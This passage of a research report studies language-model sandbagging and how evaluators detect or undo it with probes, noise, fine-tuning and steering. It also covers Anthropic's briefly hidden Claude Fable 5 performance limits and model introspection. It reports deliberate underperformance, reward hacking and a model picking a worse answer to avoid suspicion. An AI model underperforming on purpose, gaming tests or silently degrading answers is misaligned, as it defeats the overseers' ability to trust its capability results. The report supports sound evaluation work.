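After the game, Taylor and colleagues also trained probes on sandbagging itself, using transcripts in which the small honest model had followed instructions to underperform. These probes did about as well as the deception probes. They responded to Cedar on the security challenges and tic-tac-toe but not on the reasoning test, where Cedar was also sandbagging, and they failed to detect Oak.

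The researchers then examined sparse-autoencoder features in Cedar and Oak. Both models were based on Llama-3.3-70B, for which the company Goodfire had published a set of features. Some of the most active features had suggestive labels, related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. One feature, for acknowledging possible errors, was more active in Cedar on tests than on ordinary chats, but its activity was only weakly related to how much Cedar was sandbagging.

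The original Llama model's most active feature on the tests also looked suspicious. It was about explaining why the model could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. An auditor who saw this feature in a suspect model might well have counted it as evidence of sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about whether the features would have helped the blue team.

Adding random noise to the models' weights gave another weak signal. Noise can disrupt whatever holds performance down, and the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where the model was performing well.

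### Finding a fair comparison

The best comparison for a suspect model would be the same model performing as well as it can on the same tasks. The researchers could make this comparison because they had the password, but the blue team did not have it, and a real evaluator wouldn't either. The available substitutes all differ from the suspect model in some way unrelated to sandbagging.

Comparing a suspect model with a different model known to be honest can mislead, because the honest model may simply be weaker or have different habits. Yew, for example, was a copy of the honest reference model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected a model of that size to do better, and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. It ended up 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging.

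Comparing a model with itself on ordinary chats avoids this problem, but the chats differ from the test text. Maple's deception scores looked high compared with those from a small set of chats, so the blue team suspected Maple, which was an honest model. The difference disappeared when the researchers used a larger and more varied set. Making the comparison text more like the test would help, but it would then be harder to be sure that the model isn't sandbagging on that text too.

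Another option is to compare the suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from. However, any further training leaves traces in the activations, so a probe can separate the two models perfectly without detecting sandbagging. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on harmlessly fine-tuned models too. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained against the original model flagged about 99% of examples from such models, and that probes trained against matched harmless models transferred poorly to new training runs.

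*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that works directly from activations. In a Gemma-2 model trained to sandbag on multiple-choice questions, the method found a very strong anomaly on those questions. This could save an evaluator from reading many answers. But harmless training on multiple-choice questions might also produce an anomaly, so the result is better evidence that something in the model changed than that the model is underperforming on purpose.

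### Training as a test

In the second phase, the blue team tried to bring out hidden ability by training. For each test, it trained the suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model, then measured how much the suspect model's score on the whole test improved. A single solution contains little new knowledge, so a large improvement would suggest that the model already had the skill.

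This worked better than any other method in the game. Cedar improved on test after test, roughly in proportion to how much it had been holding back, and the blue team's estimate rose from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before training Oak on the security challenges. When the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13. The improvement was therefore evidence that Oak had been underperforming, but it was much larger than the amount Oak had been holding back.

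Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The honest reference model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. On tic-tac-toe, nearly every model could reach almost 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

The team hoped to detect sandbagging by training a model on one task and checking whether it improved on others. After training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the security challenges and 41 on tic-tac-toe. But the honest reference model also improved on the reasoning test after training on a programming example, and Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task, hardly improved on that kind of task when trained on others.

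Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. They recommend this kind of training before capability tests, because a developer who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why its score was low. The training requires correct examples, which can be hard to get for open-ended work such as research. The study's ten models, including five from an easier trial game, are too few to reliably estimate error rates for any of these methods.

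### Do probes work on new kinds of data?

A sandbagging probe would have to work on tests its makers never saw. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probe-based detection varies between models and struggles to generalise across types of deception. Bajwa and Poesio measured this problem in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026), training probes on Llama-3.1-8B for three related behaviours: deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy.

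They tried five kinds of probe for each behaviour. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example with the behaviour above a random example without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best scores were as follows:

| Behaviour | Examples like the training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (goal-based scenarios), 0.706 (role-play) |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
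| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

The two deception results probably differ so much because of how the data were made. In the training examples and the goal-based scenarios, the honest and deceptive versions contained the same answer and differed only in the instructions before it, while in the role-play examples the answers differed too. A perfect score on data similar to the training examples was therefore weak evidence of how the probe would do on a different kind of lie.

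The scores on new data are also somewhat optimistic, because the best kind of probe differed between datasets and an evaluator would have to choose one beforehand. However, an earlier deception probe scored 0.964 on the same role-play data with a 70-billion-parameter model, so larger models may have clearer signals.

Bajwa and Poesio did not test sandbagging, but a probe trained on a model told to underperform might similarly lose accuracy on one that does so unprompted, because that change resembles the one from their training data to the role-play examples.

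### Why cheating may be easier to detect

Probes seem to do better on reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. The hacking included reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

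The researchers subtracted average activations on simple made-up code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check what it represented, they looked for the internet text that activated it most, which included passages about computers designed to be fast only when someone runs a speed test and a program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that models reading the agent's reasoning miss.

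Withheld effort may leave a weaker signal than cheating. Cheating usually involves an action at a particular moment, such as opening a file that contains the answers. An agent that withholds effort may just not run a test or not look for another approach, and such omissions can be spread over hundreds of steps. People have also written a great deal about cheating, so a model has had many chances to learn the concept. "I could have tried harder" is a vaguer idea that also applies to nearly every honest failure.

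Examples of cheating are also much easier to collect. Researchers can find them in the logs of ordinary runs and use them to train and test a probe, whereas nearly all known examples of sandbagging come from models that researchers instructed or trained to do it. Even a mediocre probe is useful when cheating is common. If half of all runs involve cheating, and a probe flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest runs, 90% of the runs it flags will involve cheating. In the sandbagging example above, with the same error rates, fewer than one in six flagged runs involved sandbagging.

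Some sandbagging is active, though. A model that knows the right answer and writes a wrong one also acts at a particular moment, and Cedar did set off the deception probes. Internal signals might therefore reveal deliberate wrong answers better than they reveal an agent that quietly stops looking.

### What developers find in their own models

Anthropic has searched for sandbagging in the dangerous-capability tests of several Claude models. For Claude Mythos Preview, another Claude model scored 1,000 test transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Of these, 597 came from a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts that scored above a low threshold.

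Many of the flagged transcripts had an innocent explanation. In four, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it and submitted a lower-scoring answer. In five, it objected to a task on ethical grounds only after submitting a good answer.

One case looked more like sandbagging. The model had to make predictions from data and used administrator access to find the correct answers. It could have submitted predictions with almost no error but chose a version with a larger error, reasoning that a near-perfect result would look suspicious. Both versions would have passed. Anthropic notes that the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to appear less capable, but still calls the behaviour concerning.

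For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic repeated the check on 2,440 transcripts, and a researcher read nine of them. In six, the version without refusal training considered refusing a task and then made a serious attempt at it. In two others, it indicated that it would not try very hard at one harmful part of a biology task. This is close to withholding effort for a stated purpose, although Anthropic could not tell whether the work was any worse. It found no concerning sandbagging in the final model.

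Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monitoring had also found no sandbagging by Claude Opus 5, and in September it reported the same for Claude Mythos 5.1.

How reassuring this is depends on how many cases the checks would miss. If one transcript in 1,000 contained sandbagging, a grader that caught every case would have a 9% chance of finding none in 2,440 transcripts, and a grader that caught one case in ten would have a 78% chance. A low catch rate is possible, since the blue team in the auditing game read Cedar's transcripts carefully and found nothing suspicious. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among the best of the models it tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make sandbagging harder to spot in the text.

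Anthropic also monitors activations. For Mythos Preview, it flagged training transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, then discarded groups where the cause was uninteresting, such as the model reading a text about the concept. For Mythos 5, it ran probes on every transcript during most of the later training. The concepts it names include reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested, but not sandbagging or low effort. The two early stops described above were found because probes for other concepts happened to respond to them.

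### Sandbagging that nobody trained

The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, so the models didn't have to notice that they were being tested, decide that a low score was in their interest or work out how badly to do. A model that started sandbagging on its own might have to do all three, which would give a probe or someone reading its reasoning more to detect. In the trial game, one model's training was based on instructions to underperform, and the blue team caught it because it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

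Natural sandbagging could also be harder to remove or detect. A model that hides an ability for its own reasons might resist the training that easily unlocked Cedar. Or it might not represent itself as underperforming, in which case a probe for deception would not detect the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues consider both possibilities open.

Training can also cause underperformance unintentionally. If a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill but only suppresses it, the model will score below its real ability, much as Cedar did. A capability test would be just as misleading, but there would be no intention to underperform for a detector to find.

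The cases from Anthropic's transcripts are the closest to natural examples, and in them the models said they underperformed to avoid suspicion of cheating or to avoid doing harm. A probe trained on models told to act incompetent might not detect underperformance with either motive. For a more realistic test, Taylor and colleagues suggest training a model on invented documents instead of examples of underperformance, and then testing whether it can work out how to sandbag on its own.

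## Can steering recover ability that a model withholds?

On multiple-choice questions, steering can recover nearly all of the ability that researchers have told or trained a model to withhold. These methods need either examples of the model performing honestly or a set of correct answers, and someone testing a suspect model may have neither. Results are less consistent when the model must write more than a single letter.

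### How much ability comes back

To compare methods, researchers calculate what share of the lost score an intervention restores:

recovery = (steered score − sandbagging score) / (full score − sandbagging score)

A recovery of 0% means steering changed nothing, and 100% means the model did as well as it does when it isn't sandbagging. The formula needs the full score, which researchers know only because they set up the sandbagging themselves.

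In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used this measure with Llama-3.3-70B on 1,000 questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model normally answered 58.6% correctly. When the prompt warned that it was being evaluated and would be shut down if it seemed too competent, its accuracy fell to 15.6%. Steering that raised accuracy to 37.1% would therefore recover 50% of the 43-point loss.

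A small recovery can occur without the model regaining any knowledge. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, which is a recovery of (25 − 15.6)/43, or 22%. An intervention that only stopped the model from avoiding the right answers would therefore look like a partial success.

### Steering against awareness of being tested

If a model underperforms because it recognises a test, weakening that recognition might restore its score. Nguyen and colleagues derived a probe direction from the model's "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was undergoing an evaluation. The probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. But steering with probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost score in every case, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.

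The researchers also steered with 15 sparse-autoencoder features at the same four strengths. Five were related to deception or testing, five to expertise and truthfulness, and five to unrelated subjects. The highest recovery was 25%, or an accuracy of about 26%. Features for deception, testing and answering multiple-choice questions did best overall, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8% at a strength of 0.5 and 20.7% at 1, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Nguyen and colleagues are unsure whether the features changed what the model believed or just disturbed it. Since no feature did much better than guessing, disturbance could explain all these results.

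Telling the model in the prompt that it was now deployed and needn't worry about being shut down worked far better, recovering 83%. This reassurance directly contradicted the reason the model had been given for underperforming, so the result may not carry over to a model with reasons of its own. Such a model might ignore the reassurance or take it as another sign of a test. The researchers suspect that the model doesn't use the probe's representation when it sandbags. If so, this is another signal that predicts behavior without controlling it.

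### Setting a signal instead of adding to it

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, suggest another reason why steering can fail. They studied password-locked models, which answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. From activations with and without the password they computed a direction v, scaled to length 1. Instead of adding a fixed amount of v, they set the amount in each activation to t, its average value in honest runs:

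h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

The first two terms are the projection described earlier, which removes the direction. The last term adds the honest amount back. This method is called reference-grafting.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the amount of v was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers raised the amount from −28 to 68, accuracy stayed low until roughly 31, about 61% of the way, and then rose sharply. Removing the direction sets the amount to 0, which is below this threshold, and on average recovered only about a third of the lost score in this model. Adding a vector can also fall short if it leaves the amount below the threshold.

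Grafting at up to five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the withheld performance on grade-school science questions in eleven password-locked models, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Random directions recovered almost nothing. Grafting worked about as well on models that had been trained with rewards to answer wrongly whenever the prompt told them they were being evaluated. Once the layers had been chosen, two honest and two sandbagging examples were enough to recover 97% in two of the models.

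Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) found in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* that grafting at a single layer is often enough to recover withheld ability. It succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. Their explanation is that early layers write a signal to sandbag into the residual stream, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. A graft therefore fails if it is made before the last write, because the model writes the signal again, or after the answer is determined.

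These results depend on having honest runs to copy from. The researchers had the password, but an evaluator who had it could type it in instead of steering. When Le and colleagues built a reference without the password, recovery was only about 28%. Honest runs from another kind of sandbagging don't solve the problem either, since a direction from a model told to underperform recovered about 0% in a model trained to underperform.

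### Building the missing activations from correct answers

Evaluators often have the answer key even when they have no honest runs from the model. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) uses the answer key to construct the activations that are missing when a model sandbags.

They first run the locked model on a few questions with known answers. For each question, they record the activation at the last prompt token in one layer and the logits for the letters A to D. They then set target logits in which the correct letter wins. The wrong letters keep their logits, and the correct letter gets a logit 5 above the highest of them. If the logits were 3, 8, 5 and 2 and C was correct, the targets would be 3, 8, 13 and 2.

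The next step is to find one vector x that moves all the questions towards their targets when added to their activations. To do this, the researchers calculate how much each logit would change if each entry of x changed slightly. These sensitivities form a matrix J, called the Jacobian. Starting from x = 0, they take 40 small steps, each of the form

x ← x + R(next logits on the path − current logits)

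The path is a straight line from the original logits to the targets. R is a matrix derived from J that converts a desired change in the logits into a change in x. The logits and J depend on x, so the researchers recalculate them at every step.

The 40 questions give 160 logits to match, while x has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B, so many different vectors would fit. A version of R that aimed to match every target overfitted, with 92% accuracy on the 40 questions but 61% on new ones. Another version, which used only the five directions in which moving x changes the logits most, scored 84% on the 40 questions and 85% on new ones. The researchers suspect that the weaker directions are specific to individual questions.

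Adding the finished x to the locked activations gives a substitute for honest activations. The researchers then graft as usual, taking the direction and the target amount from the substitutes and applying the graft at every token of a new question. They repeat the procedure for every layer and keep the layer that does best on the questions with known answers.

They tested the method on three models, each sandbagging either because of an instruction or because of password-lock training. These are the scores of the five-direction version on 100 new grade-school science questions:

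| Model and cause of sandbagging | Sandbagging | Honest | With 4 known answers | With 40 known answers | Recovery with 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction | 4% | 96% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, training | 0% | 94% | 32% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction | 14% | 93% | 83% | 92% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B, training | 2% | 89% | 78% | 88% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction | 6% | 88% | 54% | 69% | 77% |
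| Mistral-7B, training | 2% | 91% | 31% | 72% | 79% |

Average accuracy rose from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the same 40 answers reached 88% but trained about 3,000 times as many numbers as the graft contains.

The constructed direction was almost unrelated to the one from honest runs, with a median absolute cosine similarity of 0.05. The method therefore seems to produce the right answers through a different mechanism, and its vector doesn't necessarily show how the model was hiding its ability. The constructed direction sometimes works better than real honest activations. In the Mistral model trained to sandbag, grafting in those activations left accuracy at 2%.

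### Switching off attention heads

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* uses a different method, borrowed from brain research. The researchers recorded the output of every attention head on 400 questions, after telling the model either to answer honestly or to underperform. They treated two heads as linked if their outputs varied together across the questions, kept the strongest 25% of links, and sorted the heads into groups.

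When the models sandbagged, heads had fewer links within their own group. This happened in all four models and with all four grouping methods, and every drop was larger than any change caused by rewording the honest instruction. The researchers then picked the heads that had lost the most links and set their output to zero at the last prompt token.

The tests used MMLU, WMDP and ARC-Challenge, a set of harder grade-school science questions. The table shows accuracy for two of the models. The last column is for a version that learns a small adjustment to the selected heads' output from four correct examples, instead of keeping the heads at zero.

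| Model and test | Sandbagging | Random heads off | Selected heads off | Selected heads adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24.3% | 22.4% | 53.0% | 71.4% |
| Mistral-24B, WMDP | 24.8% | 22.2% | 45.5% | 60.7% |
| Mistral-24B, ARC-Challenge | 16.5% | 14.1% | 60.5% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.3% | 27.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, WMDP | 30.3% | 28.1% | 61.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 17.8% | 16.9% | 81.5% | 89.1% |

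Switching off random heads did not help, so the choice of heads matters. Switching off the selected heads lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The size of the gain is less certain, because switching off selected heads in Mistral-24B added only 12 to 18 points in another test on all 13,228 MMLU questions. In the learned version, some of the improvement comes from the training itself, since adjusting random heads in the same way brought Mistral-24B to 55.1% on MMLU.

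The learned version raised MMLU accuracy in the other two models, from 16.5% to 76.8% in Llama-3.3-70B and from 47.3% to 63.7% in GPT-OSS-20B. The instruction to underperform had affected GPT-OSS-20B less strongly.

To avoid using the password on password-locked models, the researchers replaced honest runs with runs in which the reply began with a phrase that committed the model to stating the correct answer. The learned version then scored about 52% on two locked Mistral models. But with the opening phrase alone, one model scored 57% and the other 50%, and both did slightly better with five solved examples in the prompt. An evaluator should try such prompts before looking inside the model.

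### Adding random noise to the weights

An earlier approach needs no honest runs, and it needs correct answers only to score the test. In a paper first posted in 2024, Tice and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights. They expected the noise to disrupt the habit of underperforming before it damaged the underlying ability, so a score that rises under noise would be a sign of sandbagging.

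Adding noise was unreliable in later tests, especially on models trained to sandbag. In the auditing game from the previous section, it gave only a weak signal. Le and colleagues found that it recovered 0% to 3% in their eleven password-locked models. In the attention-head study, two password-locked models scored about 16% with noise, compared with more than 50% when the prompt contained solved examples.

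In the same study, noise worked better on models that had been instructed to fail than on those trained to fail. It raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU accuracy from 27.3% to an average of 56.5%. Llama-3.3-70B gained an average of 24 points, but the gain varied greatly between trials, and GPT-OSS-20B did slightly worse with noise than without. Noise may disrupt a model's response to an instruction more easily than behavior learned in training.

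### Releasing an ability or teaching it

Activation Flow, the learned head adjustments and the auditing game's training-based elicitation all use correct answers. If a score rises, the method may have taught the model something new instead of releasing an ability it already had. An evaluator who mistakes new learning for a hidden ability could conclude that a harmless model is hiding a dangerous skill.

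Testing on new questions shows that the model hasn't just memorised answers, and it can also expose cruder kinds of learning. When Tan and colleagues gave Activation Flow only one known answer for the trained Qwen model, the vector taught the model to favour that answer's letter. The model gave that letter on 65 of 100 new questions and scored 17%, below chance. But testing on new questions can't rule out that a vector has taught the model something more general, such as how to approach questions of that type.

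Testing the vector on a different subject is a stronger control. Le and colleagues computed grafting directions from one set of questions and applied them to another, for example from grade-school science to hazardous biology. Recovery averaged 91% to 98% across sets, depending on model size. A single vector derived from school science can't contain facts about pathogens, so that knowledge must already have been in the model. Activation Flow has passed a weaker version of this test, in which both sets of questions were about elementary science. Using 40 known answers from the first set and none from the second, it recovered about 85% on the second.

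It also helps to know the model's full score, because teaching can raise a model above it, as training did with one model in the auditing game. The grafting results stayed close to 100%. Another control is to apply the method to an honest model that lacks the skill. Any gain there would have to come from teaching. Le and colleagues applied their graft to unlocked models, but only to check for damage, and those models already scored near their ceiling.

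The locked models in the Activation Flow tests could clearly work out the answers, since they scored between 0% and 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The three locked by training had learned to give the letter after the correct one. Steering is therefore unlikely to have taught the models the answers. But the test may also be easier than a real case, because the models had already worked out the answer and steering only had to correct the last step. A model that sandbagged by never working out the answer might be harder to unlock.

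Since a steering vector can transfer between subjects, an evaluator might be able to test for dangerous knowledge by building the vector from harmless questions, without an answer key to dangerous ones. But a model that withheld only dangerous knowledge would answer the harmless questions honestly, so the evaluator would have no sandbagging runs to build the vector from.

### From single answers to long agent runs

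Multiple-choice questions are convenient to test because the decision to underperform has to show up at one token. Results are less consistent when the model writes more. Le and colleagues tested grafting on short programming problems, running the code to check whether it worked. Recovery was 92% to 105% in three models specialised for code. In Qwen3-4B, a general model, it was 39%, and the same graft lowered the unlocked model's success rate by 22 points.

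They also used rewards to train models to sandbag in free-form answers. In three of four such models, no graft restored the ability without making the text less fluent. The signal to sandbag seemed to be spread over many tokens.

A model can score well on single-letter answers even when much of the text it writes is incoherent. Some researchers make password locks harder to break with circuit breaking, which is extra training that pushes the model's activations away from their usual values whenever the password is missing. On one such model, grafting appeared to recover 89% of the withheld ability when Le and colleagues measured only the logits for the answer letters. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery with coherent text was 35%.

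An agent on a long task writes thousands of tokens and makes many decisions, so grafting would have to work throughout the run without damaging the agent's ability to use its tools. Activation Flow would also need a substitute for the answer key, because a task such as fixing a bug has no single correct multiple-choice answer. An evaluator could perhaps label individual decisions, such as running the tests instead of declaring the work finished, but Tan and colleagues tested only four-choice questions. In all the experiments in this section, researchers had told or trained the models to underperform. Le and colleagues consider it an open question whether grafting would work on sandbagging that arose on its own.

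An experiment with agents would also have to separate withheld ability from ordinary lack of effort. A vector that made a sandbagging agent check its work and continue after errors might raise its score, but it might do the same for an honest agent that tends to stop early. If both improved by the same amount, the vector would be increasing effort in general, and the result would not be evidence about sandbagging.

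## Can steering be used to make a model underperform unnoticed?

An operator who can use steering to restore a model's full performance can also use it to reduce performance, and users who see only the output may not be able to tell. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model with hidden safeguards of this kind. The company named steering vectors as one possible method, then announced a day later that it would replace the safeguards with visible ones. Separately, a model can lower its own effort without any steering, and there is only weak evidence that models can deliberately control their own activations.

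### What steering experiments already show

Several of the experiments described earlier lowered performance, and steering doesn't always leave signs in the output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated under steering while its reasoning stayed composed, and Raj's steered models did much worse on word problems than expected from their multiple-choice scores. None of these researchers was trying to hide a drop in performance from people looking for one, so their results don't show how often a reviewer would notice one.

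### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but has extra safeguards. In the launch announcement, Anthropic listed three kinds of request that would trigger them: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train another). A classifier would pass such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice.

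The 319-page system card also covered a fourth kind, which the announcement had left out. It concerned requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post, reproduces the passage. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not switch to another model. Instead, they would limit Fable's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small number of weights.

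Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It expected the model to behave almost normally in other respects. It said it worried that Fable could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who might not have matching safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions.

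Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came from both Anthropic's regular critics and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Late on June 10, Anthropic reversed the policy, apologized, and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic issued a revised system card on June 11. In its apps, flagged requests now go to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. For developers using the API, the default is to block the request and give a reason. They can opt in to an automatic switch, which is recorded in the response. These visible safeguards probably stayed in place for the next model, since the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* found no meaningful changes in the introduction to its system card, where Anthropic had described them for Fable 5.

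### What Anthropic has not published

The phrase "methods such as" leaves open whether Anthropic ever applied a steering vector to a customer's request. In the revised card, Anthropic confirms that the first version of the safeguards changed the model's capabilities while it was in effect. But it hasn't published which method it used on which requests, or how far performance fell. The 0.03% figure was an estimate, and there is no public count of the requests affected before the reversal.

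It is also unclear whether the safeguards reduced effort. Anthropic said only that they would limit "effectiveness", and a weaker answer could come from shorter reasoning, fewer checks or worse technical choices. The episode shows that a leading developer considered steering a practical way to limit a model without telling the user, but it doesn't show how well that works.

Making a model underperform unnoticed seems to have been difficult at first. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of its safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures, which it compares to the answer thrashing seen in Claude Mythos Preview. The company treated these failures as possible evidence of distress and tracked them with internal probes and outward signs. It reports that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than running the model without the safeguards.

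### Arguments for and against hiding a limit

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reproduces Anthropic's argument for hiding a safeguard, which is that this reduces false positives. People can probe a visible safeguard because they can see which requests trigger it. The classifier then has to cover a wide margin around the forbidden subject, so it also catches harmless requests. A hidden safeguard doesn't give people this feedback, so the developer can aim it more narrowly.

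The available figures fit this argument, though only roughly. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a visible switch. That limit is over 100 times the 0.03% estimated for the hidden safeguards, but the second figure is a share of traffic rather than sessions, and the two cover different subjects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a visible safeguard that was far too broad, in which the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model.

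*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* accepts that secrecy probably makes a safeguard harder to defeat, but asks why Anthropic didn't also hide its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous. Readers of the post disagreed about whether a hidden limit would fool a well-funded rival. One expected such a rival to learn to recognize the weakened answers, so only ordinary users would be deceived. Another replied that someone who has never seen the model work at full strength on this kind of task has nothing to compare the answers with.

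Honest users also have nothing to compare the output with, so they can't report a hidden safeguard that misfires. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic's earlier classifiers improved through such reports. The safeguard could also grow in scope without anyone outside the company noticing. One reader triggered the new visible switch by asking for a check of the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and said the work was good enough that they would not have known without the notice.

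More people may also suspect that the model is holding back than the safeguard actually affects. In a hypothetical comparison, thezvi argues that having 3% of queries come from people with this worry is far worse than a visible switch on 0.3% of queries. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that some AI safety researchers said they hesitated to use Fable at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would count as frontier development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". In an update after the reversal, Nathan Lambert, the researcher who wrote the piece, welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust.

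Developers already limit models in ways users can't see, which someone could cite in defense of secret steering. thezvi points out that every AI company trains its models to avoid some kinds of output, often without knowing exactly what the training suppresses. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* explains that changes made while a model runs raise a further problem, because an operator can introduce or withdraw them quickly, apply them to a small group or even one person, and use them to override what the developer trained the model to do. Under Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, Claude should help as well as it can or be open about where it is falling short. A model trained to follow that rule will still break it if the operator secretly steers it into giving a worse answer.

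Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the aim is to disturb as few requests as possible, but much weaker when someone uses the model's performance as evidence. A researcher who benchmarks a model on building training systems and gets a low score would have to consider a hidden limit as well as inability, poor prompting and early stopping. The low rate of 0.03% is little reassurance, because the affected requests would be concentrated in the subject being tested.

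### Can a model change its own internal states?

A model can underperform without controlling its activations, by choosing a wrong answer or stopping early. But if it could also change its activations at will, evaluators would have less reason to trust probes, which already raise false alarms.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found some evidence that models can control their own activations when told to "think about" a concept or offered an incentive to do so. Naming a concept in an instruction activates it to some extent anyway, so only the difference between telling the model to think about it and telling it not to would count as control. Lindsey describes the introspective abilities in the study as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

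Thinking about a named concept is also very different from lowering one's own effort. To lower its effort through its activations, a model would have to shift them in a direction that affects how hard it works and keep them there through many steps of a task. It would also need a reason to do this without being asked, and Lindsey's result doesn't show any of these things.

Researchers have done more work on whether a model can detect that someone else has changed its activations. If it could, a user might ask a model whether its operator was steering it. In these experiments, they add a steering vector for a concept, then ask the model whether it detects anything unusual and what the concept is. Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false positives in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it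 had been trained to be, which suggests that the later stages of training bring out most of the ability.

*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found that a model can carry signs of detecting an injected concept without reporting them. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept into the earlier part of its context, but next-word predictions decoded from its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection in AI might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

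The model was less good at identifying the concept. Kulveit measured how much its answers revealed about which of nine concepts had been injected, and the new prompt raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If the nine were equally common, perfect identification would give

log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

so the answers contained about a third of the possible information.

Even the improved detection rate would be of little use for finding rare steering. Suppose an operator steers 300 of a million requests and the model detects steering as well as Kulveit's did, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It would report about 120 of the steered requests but also raise about 6,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its reports would be right. A model with no false positives would do far better. Macar and colleagues found none in their tests, but the tests would have to be very large to rule out a false-positive rate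 that matters at this scale. A vector that reduces effort may also be harder to notice than one for an unrelated concept.

Shiller's review *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) gives further reason for caution. Shiller repeated the injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The results were "fairly messy", and other factors could account for much of what had looked like introspection. Shiller considers the question open because only the leading companies can directly examine the models most likely to be able to introspect. Shiller puts the burden on researchers at those companies to show that their models are different. The review covers the detection of injected concepts, so it doesn't directly test Lindsey's finding that models can change their activations on request.

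### What disclosure, logs and comparisons could establish

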